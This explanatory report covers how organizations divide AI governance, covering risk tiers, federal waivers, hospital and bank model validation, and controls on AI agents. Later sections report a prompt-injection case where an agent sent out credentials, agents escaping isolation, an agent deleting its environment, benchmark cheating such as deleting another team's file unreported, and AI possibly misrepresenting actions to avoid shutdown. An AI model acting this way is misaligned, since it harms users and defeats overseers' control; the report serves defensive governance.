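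Some agencies changed the risk labels on their AI uses around April 3, 2026, the deadline for high-impact uses to comply or stop. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at one laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. An office assistant and a records system may well belong in the low tier, but changing a label just as the high-impact requirements take effect invites suspicion, and only a reviewer outside the unit can settle whether the change was right.

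Units can also classify too cautiously. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work is the one who justifies the decision. It issued the memo because it thought agencies were being "overly cautious." Here the central body wanted more AI use and the units were holding back, though headquarters is usually pictured as the more careful side.

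Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will probably have a large influence on who gets the job. The objection seems right wherever reviewers are busy. The insurance group's claims handlers check the sorting tool's work on quiet days but approve it without checking after a storm, so by OPM's reasoning the tool could change from low-impact to high-impact from one day to the next. It would be safer to classify a tool by how people use it when they are busiest.

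### Waivers and missed deadlines

Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary.

Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop's April check found one waiver at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

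One reason may be that an agency can miss a requirement without asking permission. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Missing paperwork does not prove that a safeguard is missing, and several agencies filled gaps by April, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which completed its entries for 90 deployed uses. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, both heavy users of AI in law enforcement, had posted no update. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using systems that don't comply, but this rule has little force if nobody outside the agency enforces it.

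The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer much broader power. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One prohibition covers improper large-scale surveillance. Critics pointed out that the privacy and civil rights offices have no independent role in reviewing waivers, and that waivers never expire. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. But OMB's reporting rules cover waivers of OMB's own safeguards, so they may not apply when the department waives a prohibition found only in its own directive.

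M-25-21 also gives chief AI officers conflicting duties, because it makes them responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing its risks. An organization could reduce the conflict by giving the power to waive safeguards to someone whose success does not depend on how much AI the organization adopts.

### Uses that change after approval

An approval covers a tool's uses at the time of review. The two claims handlers who began drafting rejection letters with the tool did not install anything new, so nothing clearly prompted the motor claims unit to classify it again.

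M-25-21 addresses this by defining a "significant modification" as a change to a system or its context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new purpose counts, even if the software stays the same. The definition is sensible, but someone must notice the change. Software can automatically alert the risk office when a vendor installs a new model, an agent gains a new permission, or a tool's workload triples. It is much less likely to detect that people are using the same answers for a new purpose.

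Approvals that expire would help keep records current. Suppose each approved tool has a 20 percent chance per year of an important, unreported change in the tool or how it is used. After three years, 49 percent of the approvals would be out of date. If units had to renew every approval annually, that share would never exceed about 20 percent.

Organizations also create this problem when they reuse systems to save money. OMB tells agencies to share their AI models and code across the government, and the Department of Homeland Security's new directive does the same. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned in the FedScoop article that one office may adopt a model that another office reviewed for a different mission, with different consequences for privacy and civil rights. The second office can reasonably rely on the first one's security tests, but it needs its own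 assessment of how the model will affect people.

Pilots are another way for an unreviewed use to become routine. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum safeguards if it is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of federal uses with a known status were in a pilot or an earlier stage. The exemption is useful because a unit often can't learn how a tool behaves without trying it. But a pilot without a fixed end date and a limit on the number of people affected can become an ordinary service without anyone approving it.

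### A hundred small risks

Even if units classify everything correctly and nothing changes, a tier system can miss the total risk, because it judges each use separately. Suppose the insurance group's risk office reviews any use with at least a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious incident. The units have 100 deployments, each with a 0.5 percent chance, and the incidents are independent. None of them needs a review, yet the chance of at least one serious incident in a year is

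1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The total depends on the number of deployments as well as on the risk of each:

| Deployments | Chance of an incident at 0.5% each | Chance of an incident at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 39% | 10% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% |

If many of the tools share one model, incidents will tend to be rarer but larger, as in the earlier example with twenty units.

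The group could lower the threshold to 0.1 percent, but then the office would have to review all 100 deployments. A better option may be to give each of the twenty units a yearly risk allowance of 0.5 percentage points. A unit could deploy one tool with a 0.5 percent chance of an incident or five with a 0.1 percent chance each. The group's total risk would stay just below 10 percent, and a unit would gain nothing by splitting a large use into several small ones.

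Nobody can measure risks this small by watching a single tool, because it would run for 200 years on average before an incident. If a unit has five tools and no serious incidents in three years, it can be 95 percent confident only that the average yearly risk per tool is below about 18 percent. If all 100 tools in the group have the same record, the group can be equally confident that the average is below 1 percent. The center can therefore learn more about small risks than any unit can, but only if every unit reports its incidents. Near misses should be even more informative, because they happen more often.

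### A group of more than fifty units

That kind of reporting was largely missing from the most detailed study of AI governance in a decentralized company. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined a multinational group with more than fifty business units in retail, hospitality and other industries from June 2024 to May 2025. Four of the nine authors were at Stanford University and five at the luxury goods company LVMH. They interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents about systems the group had developed itself, such as tools for recommending products and forecasting sales.

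The group had a charter of principles for responsible AI that formally applied to every unit, but it was still building ways to check compliance, and much of the central guidance was advisory. The guidance's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether a unit had someone who championed it. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others measured only performance. Staff had plenty of tools for such tests but often didn't know which measures mattered for their own use.

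High-risk projects often had no single escalation path. Units could handle an incident without telling the rest of the organization, and teams shared lessons inconsistently, if at all. This matters more than usual in a group like this one, because its units had developed more than half of their AI systems jointly with the center. A fault that one unit found in a shared system might well have affected several others.

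Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose three layers:

- **A shared foundation.** The center sets minimum standards, including a charter, templates for documentation, a checklist for spotting high-risk uses, and clear roles.
- **Advice and tools.** Central teams provide training, testing tools and a simple way to report problems, and try out the guidelines on the group's own shared systems.
- **Local implementation.** Units apply the tools, monitor their models, carry out internal reviews and report incidents.

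They also advise companies to prioritize visibility over control. The center should know where units use AI, how they evaluate it and who does so, without prescribing every step. This is good advice for most uses. Units will register more of their uses if doing so takes ten minutes than if it triggers a six-week review, and the center needs a nearly complete register to add up small risks. But visibility alone won't stop a payments agent from emptying an account. The proposal does not explicitly give the center the power to refuse a high-risk use, so a company adopting it would have to decide who holds that power.

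The three-layer proposal is also untested, although the study's diagnosis of the problem is credible. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues did not examine the systems' code or data, or compare incidents, delays or costs before and after a change. The company helped choose the systems they studied and employed more than half of the researchers. This gave them unusual access but may have made some criticisms harder to publish. The findings are most convincing where they are unflattering to the company, as with the missing escalation path.

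### Hospitals and purchased models

Hospitals are an especially clear example of why central approval can't replace local testing. Suppose a purchased alarm detects 80 percent of patients with a dangerous condition and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. In a hospital where 10 percent of patients have the condition, 47 percent of the alarms are correct. In a hospital where only 2 percent have it, 14 percent of the same tool's alarms are correct, and nurses will soon learn to ignore them.

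The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals could use it through software from Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the higher risk score to the one who developed sepsis 63 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent. At the alert level they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Epic later revised the model, but each hospital would have needed its own test to know whether it had the same problem.

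Many hospitals do not run such tests. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) draws on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65 percent of which used predictive models. Among the hospitals that used them, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system and 44 percent had checked a model for bias. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system or had higher profit margins were more likely to test. This suggests that hospitals often skip testing because they lack staff and money.

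The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest health system, has less choice because OMB presumes that AI used in diagnosis or treatment is high-impact. Some of its tools help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. M-25-21 also covers cases where a vendor keeps its code and data secret. The agency must then test the system from outside, either by running cases through it and observing the outputs or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The first method is safer because a vendor that runs the test has a reason to present the results favorably.

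A hospital system can divide both this work and the decision between its central office and its hospitals. The central office can employ the statisticians and design one test for all the hospitals. Each hospital supplies its own patients' records, and its doctors and nurses judge whether the alarms come early enough to be useful.

### Banks and model risk

Banks have reviewed models this way for much longer. American regulators issued detailed guidance on "model risk" in 2011, mainly with credit and trading models in mind, and replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sorts models by "materiality," which depends on how much business a model affects and what the bank uses it for. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material. More important models need more rigorous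 oversight.

The guidance addresses several weaknesses of risk tiers. It describes extra analysis as sound practice when a bank uses a model beyond its original purpose. It also recommends assessing risk in aggregate, because several models may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail together. Banks normally validate a model before its first use, but in an emergency they can deploy it early with tighter limits or closer monitoring. A bank remains responsible for checking a purchased model even if the vendor won't reveal how it works.

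The most useful idea is the banking standard of "effective challenge," meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organization to force a change. OMB also requires an independent reviewer, but the reviewer's comments simply go to the official who accepts the risk. The banking standard is stricter, and it fits Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks where risk managers had more standing suffered fewer extreme losses.

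Local experts can do part of the work of challenging a model. Before deploying new lending models, one organization described by Lanzolla and colleagues ran 100 existing client files through each model and asked the managers who knew the clients to compare its recommendations with their own. The team investigated each disagreement, since the model's recommendation might reflect something the managers had missed. A test of this size is good at catching common errors. If a model misjudges 3 percent of clients, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one misjudged client, but if it misjudges 1 in 1,000, the chance is only about 10 percent.

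The 2026 guidance is weak in two respects. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. If the insurance group were a bank, the guidance would cover a traditional statistical model for sorting claims but not the language model the group uses.

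Regulators began to fill this gap within months. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. Later in the year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. The framework covers agents and includes sample risk tiers. State regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Examiners' questions can influence a bank even without a binding rule, because managers prefer to have an answer ready.

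### How common each arrangement is

No good survey shows how many organizations approve AI uses centrally, how many leave approval to units and how many split it. The closest large one is probably *The State of AI* (2025) by the consulting firm McKinsey, which surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024. Respondents often reported that their organizations fully centralized AI risk and compliance work, as well as data governance. For technical staff and the adoption of AI tools, they most often reported a mixture of centralized and decentralized arrangements. This fits a federated arrangement, but McKinsey asked where the work was done, not who could refuse a use, so a company with a central policy team but no central veto might have counted as centralized. The answers are also more than two years old.

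Smaller studies also suggest a mixture of central and local control. Engel and Duske (2025), in *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*, interviewed nine AI governance leaders at multinational organizations and concluded that senior executives should be accountable while specialists throughout the organization carry out the work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, produced with the Boston Consulting Group, asked 12 experts whether one function should manage responsible AI. Half agreed that it should, but 11 of the 12 described some combination of central and local management. These are opinions about what works, and several of the people who gave them ran central AI teams.

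Claims that a particular arrangement improves results deserve more skepticism. McKinsey reported that a chief executive's oversight of AI governance was among the factors most closely correlated with a larger effect of generative AI on profits. But respondents estimated that effect themselves, and people whose chief executive takes an interest in AI may be inclined to report good news. Successful projects may also attract a chief executive's attention rather than result from it. McKinsey and the Boston Consulting Group both sell advice on adopting AI, so they benefit when executives see a need to reorganize. The correlation may still be real, but it is a poor reason to move decisions to headquarters.

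### What a central team can and can't do

The experts on the MIT panel said a central team can set one standard, hire specialists whom no single unit could afford, and save each unit from inventing its own process. They said it also gives everyone an obvious place to take a problem, something the group studied by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues often lacked. Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argued that engineering, security and legal staff should each handle their own part of the work, but that someone must see all of it.

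The main argument against a central team is that it puts very different projects through the same process. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership, the one panelist quoted as strongly disagreeing with centralization, said this becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex. She also said that the people who develop a system should share responsibility for it. The Punjab purchasing experiment somewhat supports the objection for simple tools such as the leave chatbot, but not for an agent that can open every unit's files.

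How broadly the organization defines the team's job also matters. If the insurance group's risk office is responsible for any use of AI, it will have to deal with every spreadsheet and email program that gains an AI feature. But if it is responsible only for official AI projects, it will miss those features and any shadow AI. The office can avoid both problems by recording a broad range of uses in the register and reviewing only a narrow set of them.

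A small central team can extend its reach by recruiting "champions" in the units. Intel has a central council that reviews projects throughout their life, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins of Intel Labs told the MIT panel that adding a network of champions to such a team helps. Champions know the local work and can raise concerns early, but they usually depend on the unit's manager for their pay and promotion. In the group of fifty units, guidance was sometimes only as influential as the local champion. Where this happens, the units without a champion may need the most help.

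A central team can also make units more willing to use AI. Federal technologists told Brookings that explicit permission from a supportive superior had helped them get projects beyond the pilot stage, and that White House directives had given them cover. The insurance group's risk office could do the same by publishing a list of uses that need no approval, with the conditions for each. A manager who wanted the leave chatbot could then buy it right away, and if it gave someone a wrong answer about holidays, she could show that she had followed the rules.

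## Who authorizes, watches and stops AI agents

A list of pre-approved uses suits the leave chatbot because the manager knows roughly what it will keep doing, which is answering questions. An AI agent, however, keeps choosing new actions after its launch. If the insurance group's payments agent settles 200 bills a day, the launch review covered the agent's instructions, tools and limits, and perhaps some trial runs, but none of those payments.

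An agent can also end up with more power than anyone meant it to have. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia (ASD's ACSC), the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off because the logs show these as the actions of a trusted agent.

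Some agents can start other agents. If one approved agent starts three helpers, each helper starts three more, and each of those starts three more, there are 40 agents in total. Large groups of agents can also behave in ways that reviewing a single agent would not reveal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

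Governments began publishing advice on agents in 2026. Singapore launched its framework in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA issued a revised version in May. The six cybersecurity agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the payments agent. But most of their guide explains how to control agents with considerable powers, so they evidently don't expect everyone to follow that advice.

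### Identity and registration

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and listing it in a central registry. The company's systems should refuse any agent that is not in the registry, and someone should regularly compare the registry with the agents running.

A registry that controls access is much stronger than the inventories that government bodies keep, because an unregistered agent can't open anything. A unit that wants its agent to read claims files, for example, has to register it, regardless of the penalty for hiding it.

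The registry has a large gap because the file server cannot tell an employee from an agent using her login. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that somebody in the organization has already connected an agent to something without telling the security team. Clinton also warns that refusing requests to connect agents leads to shadow adoption, which leaves the team with no data at all. One answer is to make the approved route easier. Anthropic, for example, steers its non-technical teams toward a central platform where they can host the apps they build.

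The center is best placed to issue identities, since the claims system has to recognize an agent from the payments unit. The unit is better placed to name an owner who answers for each agent and to notice when the agent's job is over. The risk office can see that an agent has been running for six months, but not that the storm backlog it was meant to clear disappeared in March. An identity could expire after 90 days unless the owner renews it.

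The registry should also show which agent started each helper agent, so that somebody can trace the helper back to a person. A clear line of command may help the agents too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a defined request and result, and do worse as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy.

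### Permissions

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do even when it misunderstands its task or someone tricks it. In a case reported by the news site Forkast, a researcher fooled an employee into starting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with a malicious prompt. The agent read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. It did so in 24 of 25 repeat attempts. The model's safeguards failed because the instruction came from its legitimate user. An agent blocked from either reading the credentials or contacting outside addresses could not have carried out the instruction.

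The six agencies describe a related problem called the "confused deputy," in which someone with few permissions uses an agent's broader permissions. In their example, an agent that installs security patches can write to almost any file. When an employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both. The remedy is to check who is asking as well as which agent is acting.

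They also recommend that:

- an agent gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts
- the company's systems check permission at each request, so that a decision made at launch cannot go stale
- agents cannot change their own permissions
- when one agent passes its powers to another, the system records this and sets an expiry time.

For the second of these, the agencies favor a central decision point that approves or denies every request. The center is well placed to run it because it can see when different administrators have granted permissions that are dangerous in combination, such as creating vendors and paying them.

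A unit knows better than the risk office which files and tools its work requires, but it tends to ask for too many because a missing permission stops its work immediately, while an unnecessary one rarely causes trouble, and any trouble may fall on another unit. The risk office can correct for this without understanding the work by withdrawing permissions that go unused. For example, if the payments agent hasn't used its permission to create vendors for 30 days, the office can withdraw it and let the unit ask again.

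A central decision point also makes every agent in the group depend on it. If it fails, either all of them stop or all of them run unchecked. The agencies prefer agents to stop and call a person when something is uncertain. Stopping is the safer default for payments, provided that the unit still has people who can pay urgent bills by hand.

### Approving single actions

Some actions are risky even within an agent's permissions, but having a person approve each one can require a large staff. Suppose each of the group's twenty units runs 50 agents, for a total of 1,000, and each agent proposes 40 consequential actions a day, such as paying a bill or rejecting a claim. If each review takes three minutes, reviewing all 40,000 actions takes 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight-hour days.

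An automatic filter could pass most actions and escalate 1 percent, or 400 a day, for human review. Two or three people could handle the 20 hours of daily review this requires. But if 20 of the day's actions are dangerous and the filter misses 5 percent of them, one dangerous action a day goes ahead without review.

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Dangerous actions that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
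| People review everything | 2,000 hours | None |
| Filter misses 5% | 20 hours | 1 per day |
| Filter misses 17% | 20 hours | 3.4 per day |
| Filter misses 5%, and permissions rule out 15 of the 20 dangerous actions | 20 hours | 1 every four days |

The 17 percent comes from a real product, Claude Code, which has a mode in which a model approves actions in place of the user. Forkast reports that this mode blocked about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and let through about 17 percent of "overeager" actions, those that went further than they should have. An overeager action isn't necessarily dangerous, so the figure may not apply to payments, but it suggests that a 5 percent miss rate is not a pessimistic assumption.

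Reviewing everything is also less safe than the table implies. Anthropic found that Claude Code users paid less attention to each permission request as they saw more of them. They approved about 93 percent of requests, though that rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably fine.

The same thing could happen with the 400 escalated actions. Only 19 of them are dangerous, so a reviewer sees about 20 harmless actions for each dangerous one. If she catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones, she lets another 3.8 through each day, nearly four times as many as the filter misses. The company would then gain more from giving reviewers fewer and clearer cases than from improving the filter.

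A second filter helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Two independent filters that each miss 5 percent of dangerous actions would together miss one every 20 days. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, like those of the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study, they would miss more than one every two days. The six agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

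Permissions help more because they block some dangerous actions before they reach a filter. They also save time. Forkast reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, cut its permission requests by 84 percent. A similar cut would reduce the staff needed for full review in the insurance group from 250 people to 40, which is more realistic but still too many.

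The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide which actions need a person's approval. They suggest sorting actions by likely harm and by how easy they are to reverse, which applies risk tiers to single actions. The center should set the rules for approval, since a unit in a hurry would be tempted to relax them.

The units should handle most of the escalated cases. Split among twenty units, 400 cases a day come to 20 each, which is an hour's work for someone who knows the garages and the customers. The six-person risk office would spend nearly half its time on the same work and know less about each case. It could instead focus on actions that affect another unit and check a sample of the rest.

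Developers already run large teams of AI agents with no person approving each action. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, and its only outside connection was a gateway to the Claude model, a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

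The experiment shows that automatic checks can keep up with 1,000 agents, but the task was unusually easy to contain. The agents needed nothing from the outside world, and software could verify every step of the proof. By contrast, the insurance group's agents have to move money, and no program can establish that a claim was rightly rejected.

### Logs and monitoring

Automatic filters miss some actions, so someone has to look for problems afterward. Monitoring is becoming harder as agents grow more capable and work faster than people can follow.

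Logs of agents' work are long and repetitive, and the six agencies warn that it is hard to extract useful information from them. Rerunning a job may not show what went wrong either, because an agent can act differently on the same request.

The center should store the logs where agents can't change them and can read only what they need. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it, which would have stopped the patching agent in their example. Logs should also name the person behind each request, because otherwise an attacker who works through a trusted agent leaves records that look normal.

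Interpreting the agents' logs takes both central analysts and staff in the business units. Forty payments to one garage in a day would worry a central analyst, but the motor claims staff know that there was a hailstorm in that town. Only the central analyst would notice three slightly odd payments to the same garage from three different units. The units can tell the central analysts what a normal week looks like, and the analysts can send anything that doesn't fit back to the units.

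### The power to stop an agent

The unit that uses an agent can usually stop it fastest because its staff notice problems first. Suppose a faulty agent wrongly pays a $300 bill every minute. If a handler is allowed to stop it and does so after ten minutes, the organization loses $3,000. If the agent runs for four hours because she has to wait for the risk office, the organization loses $72,000.

It makes sense to let any handler stop an agent without justifying it first. Giving many people a veto over new tools leads a company to reject too many good ones, but that is less of a concern with stopping agents. A mistaken stop causes some delay, and someone can restart the agent the same afternoon.

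The center needs its own power to stop agents. A manager whose targets depend on an agent may be slow to switch it off, especially if the harm falls on another unit. And when a vendor's update makes a model shared by twenty units unreliable, someone has to stop the agents in all of them without waiting for twenty managers to agree. After a serious incident, the risk office should also approve the restart, because the unit that runs the agent has the most to gain from declaring the problem solved.

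A company needs to be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. The six agencies note that AI systems may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. The company can cancel the agent's keys, so that every system refuses its requests. It must also cancel the keys of the agent's helpers, which is another reason to record who started them. In Anthropic's experiment, closing the gateway would presumably have cut off all 1,000 agents at once.

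Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause damage. If the payments agent has paid a garage but has not yet marked the claim as settled, it may pay again when it restarts. The unit knows which tasks are half finished and who can take over. The agencies advise designing agents so that operators can restore an earlier version known to work, and testing the response to incidents in advance. A yearly drill in which each unit turns off its agents for a morning would show whether it can still work without them.

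### Amazon's outages

Amazon is the best-known case of a large company reconsidering how much its staff may do with agents. It did so after outages in late 2025 and early 2026, although it disputes much of this account.

According to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused several outages at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. In December 2025, Kiro deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in, and the outage that followed lasted 13 hours. Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed people rather than AI.

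In early March, some customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts on Amazon's shopping site. More than 22,000 users reported problems, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several severe outages within a week, including one that lasted six hours. On March 10, Amazon held a meeting about the failures.

The two accounts of what followed differ:

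| | Financial Times, citing internal documents | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | A "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes, among other causes | Only one of the incidents involved AI, and none involved AI-written code |
| New approval rule | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | No such requirement |
| The meeting | Mandatory, for a "deep dive" into the outages | A regular weekly review of operations |

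The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that the internal briefing blamed new uses of generative AI that did not yet have good safeguards. According to Tech Brew, CNBC reported that the reference to generative AI was removed from the document before the meeting. In the one incident Amazon linked to AI, the company said an engineer had acted on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki," as quoted by Wharton.

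The two accounts are partly compatible, because an engineer who follows an agent's bad advice can cause an AI-related outage without deploying any AI-written code. The dispute over the approval rule is harder to resolve. The Financial Times had an internal email from a senior vice president, but Amazon denied that the rule existed. Amazon may have considered the rule and dropped it, or applied it less widely than the email suggested. Wharton's treatment of the new reviews as fact does not settle the dispute.

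The reported rule would have taken a lot of senior engineers' time. If ten junior engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a day and a senior engineer needs 15 minutes to review each one, the reviews take 12.5 hours a day, more than one and a half senior engineers' working days. The rule also might not have prevented the incident Amazon described, because a reviewer who checks a change for coding errors may not know that the advice behind it came from an old wiki page. The team that owns the wiki is best placed to prevent that by keeping it current or marking old pages.

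A different control, tighter permissions, would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment in the December outage, whether one blames Kiro or the people who allowed it to do so. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Tech Brew that a person acts with some understanding of what she should not do, whereas an AI system will use whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal.

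### Should units choose their own models?

How often an agent misuses its access depends heavily on the model behind it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

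Gray Swan tested 20 models. These eight show the range, with some of the figures from Faisal's report:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
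| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A difference this large is a strong argument against letting units choose models freely. A unit that picks a model for its price or speed may not see what the model does to other teams' files. In the earlier example, if a worse model raised dangerous actions from 20 to 100 a day, the same filter would miss five a day instead of one.

The center has to approve particular model versions, not just vendors, because cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. But it should not read too much into small gaps. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it may be no worse than some models ranked above it. These percentages also don't predict how often an agent would cheat in daily work, where the temptations may be fewer or different. No developer can assume that its models are free of the problem. *Cheating behaviour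 in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's own capability evaluations.

The best model also depends on the job. Faisal reports that the ranking changed in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest in that test. Resistance to these attacks is very important for a claims agent that opens emails from strangers, but matters very little for an agent that only tidies internal files.

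The insurance group could therefore have the center set minimum scores on several tests and publish a list of models that meet them. Each unit would choose from the list and try the candidates on its own work. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so if a strict list included only those, a fault shared by one company's models could affect many units at once.

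The center should also repeat some of the tests itself. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. No public test includes the group's own files, tools and permissions.

### Authority that grows with an agent's record

The six agencies recommend that companies give an AI agent narrow access at first, widen it step by step as the agent proves reliable, and reduce it after failures. They also suggest giving agents trust scores that fall when monitoring detects unusual behavior.

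Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns this idea into a mathematical rule. The organization combines the AI's recommendation with one from a method it has already tested:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × tested method's recommendation

The AI's authority is the weight α, between 0 and 1, given to its recommendation. Suppose the AI recommends setting aside $1,000 for a claim and the old method gives $600. If α is 0.25, the company sets aside $700. As evidence comes in, the organization updates its beliefs about current conditions and the AI's reliability, then chooses a new α, taking later decisions into account. It does not treat the AI's stated confidence as proof that the AI is right, which is sensible because an unreliable model can also be confident.

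Dixon compared this rule with five simpler ones, including a fixed α and an α that depends on the AI's confidence. The adaptive rule scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the tested method did better. These results come from artificial data, though Dixon also ran the rule on historical market data. The adaptive rule is designed to maximize the same objective that the scores measure, so its success is less surprising than it may sound. No organization handed authority to an agent in these tests.

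The formula works less well for yes-or-no actions, such as rejecting a claim, than for amounts of money, where a company can move a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate. For yes-or-no actions, the company would have to widen the agent's authority in other ways, such as by raising the payment limit.

A more serious weakness is that the failures that matter may be rare. Suppose the payments agent has settled 1,000 small bills without a serious error, and the unit proposes to let it pay bills of up to $50,000 without review. After n independent trials with no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3 percent here. If a failure loses the full $50,000, the expected loss could still be as high as $150 per payment, while three minutes of a reviewer's time costs perhaps $2.

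To justify dropping a review that would catch such failures, the unit would have to show a failure rate below 1 in 25,000. That requires about 75,000 payments without a failure, which would take one agent more than five years at 40 a day. Fifty agents doing the same work on the same model could process that many in about five and a half weeks, so the center can help by pooling results.

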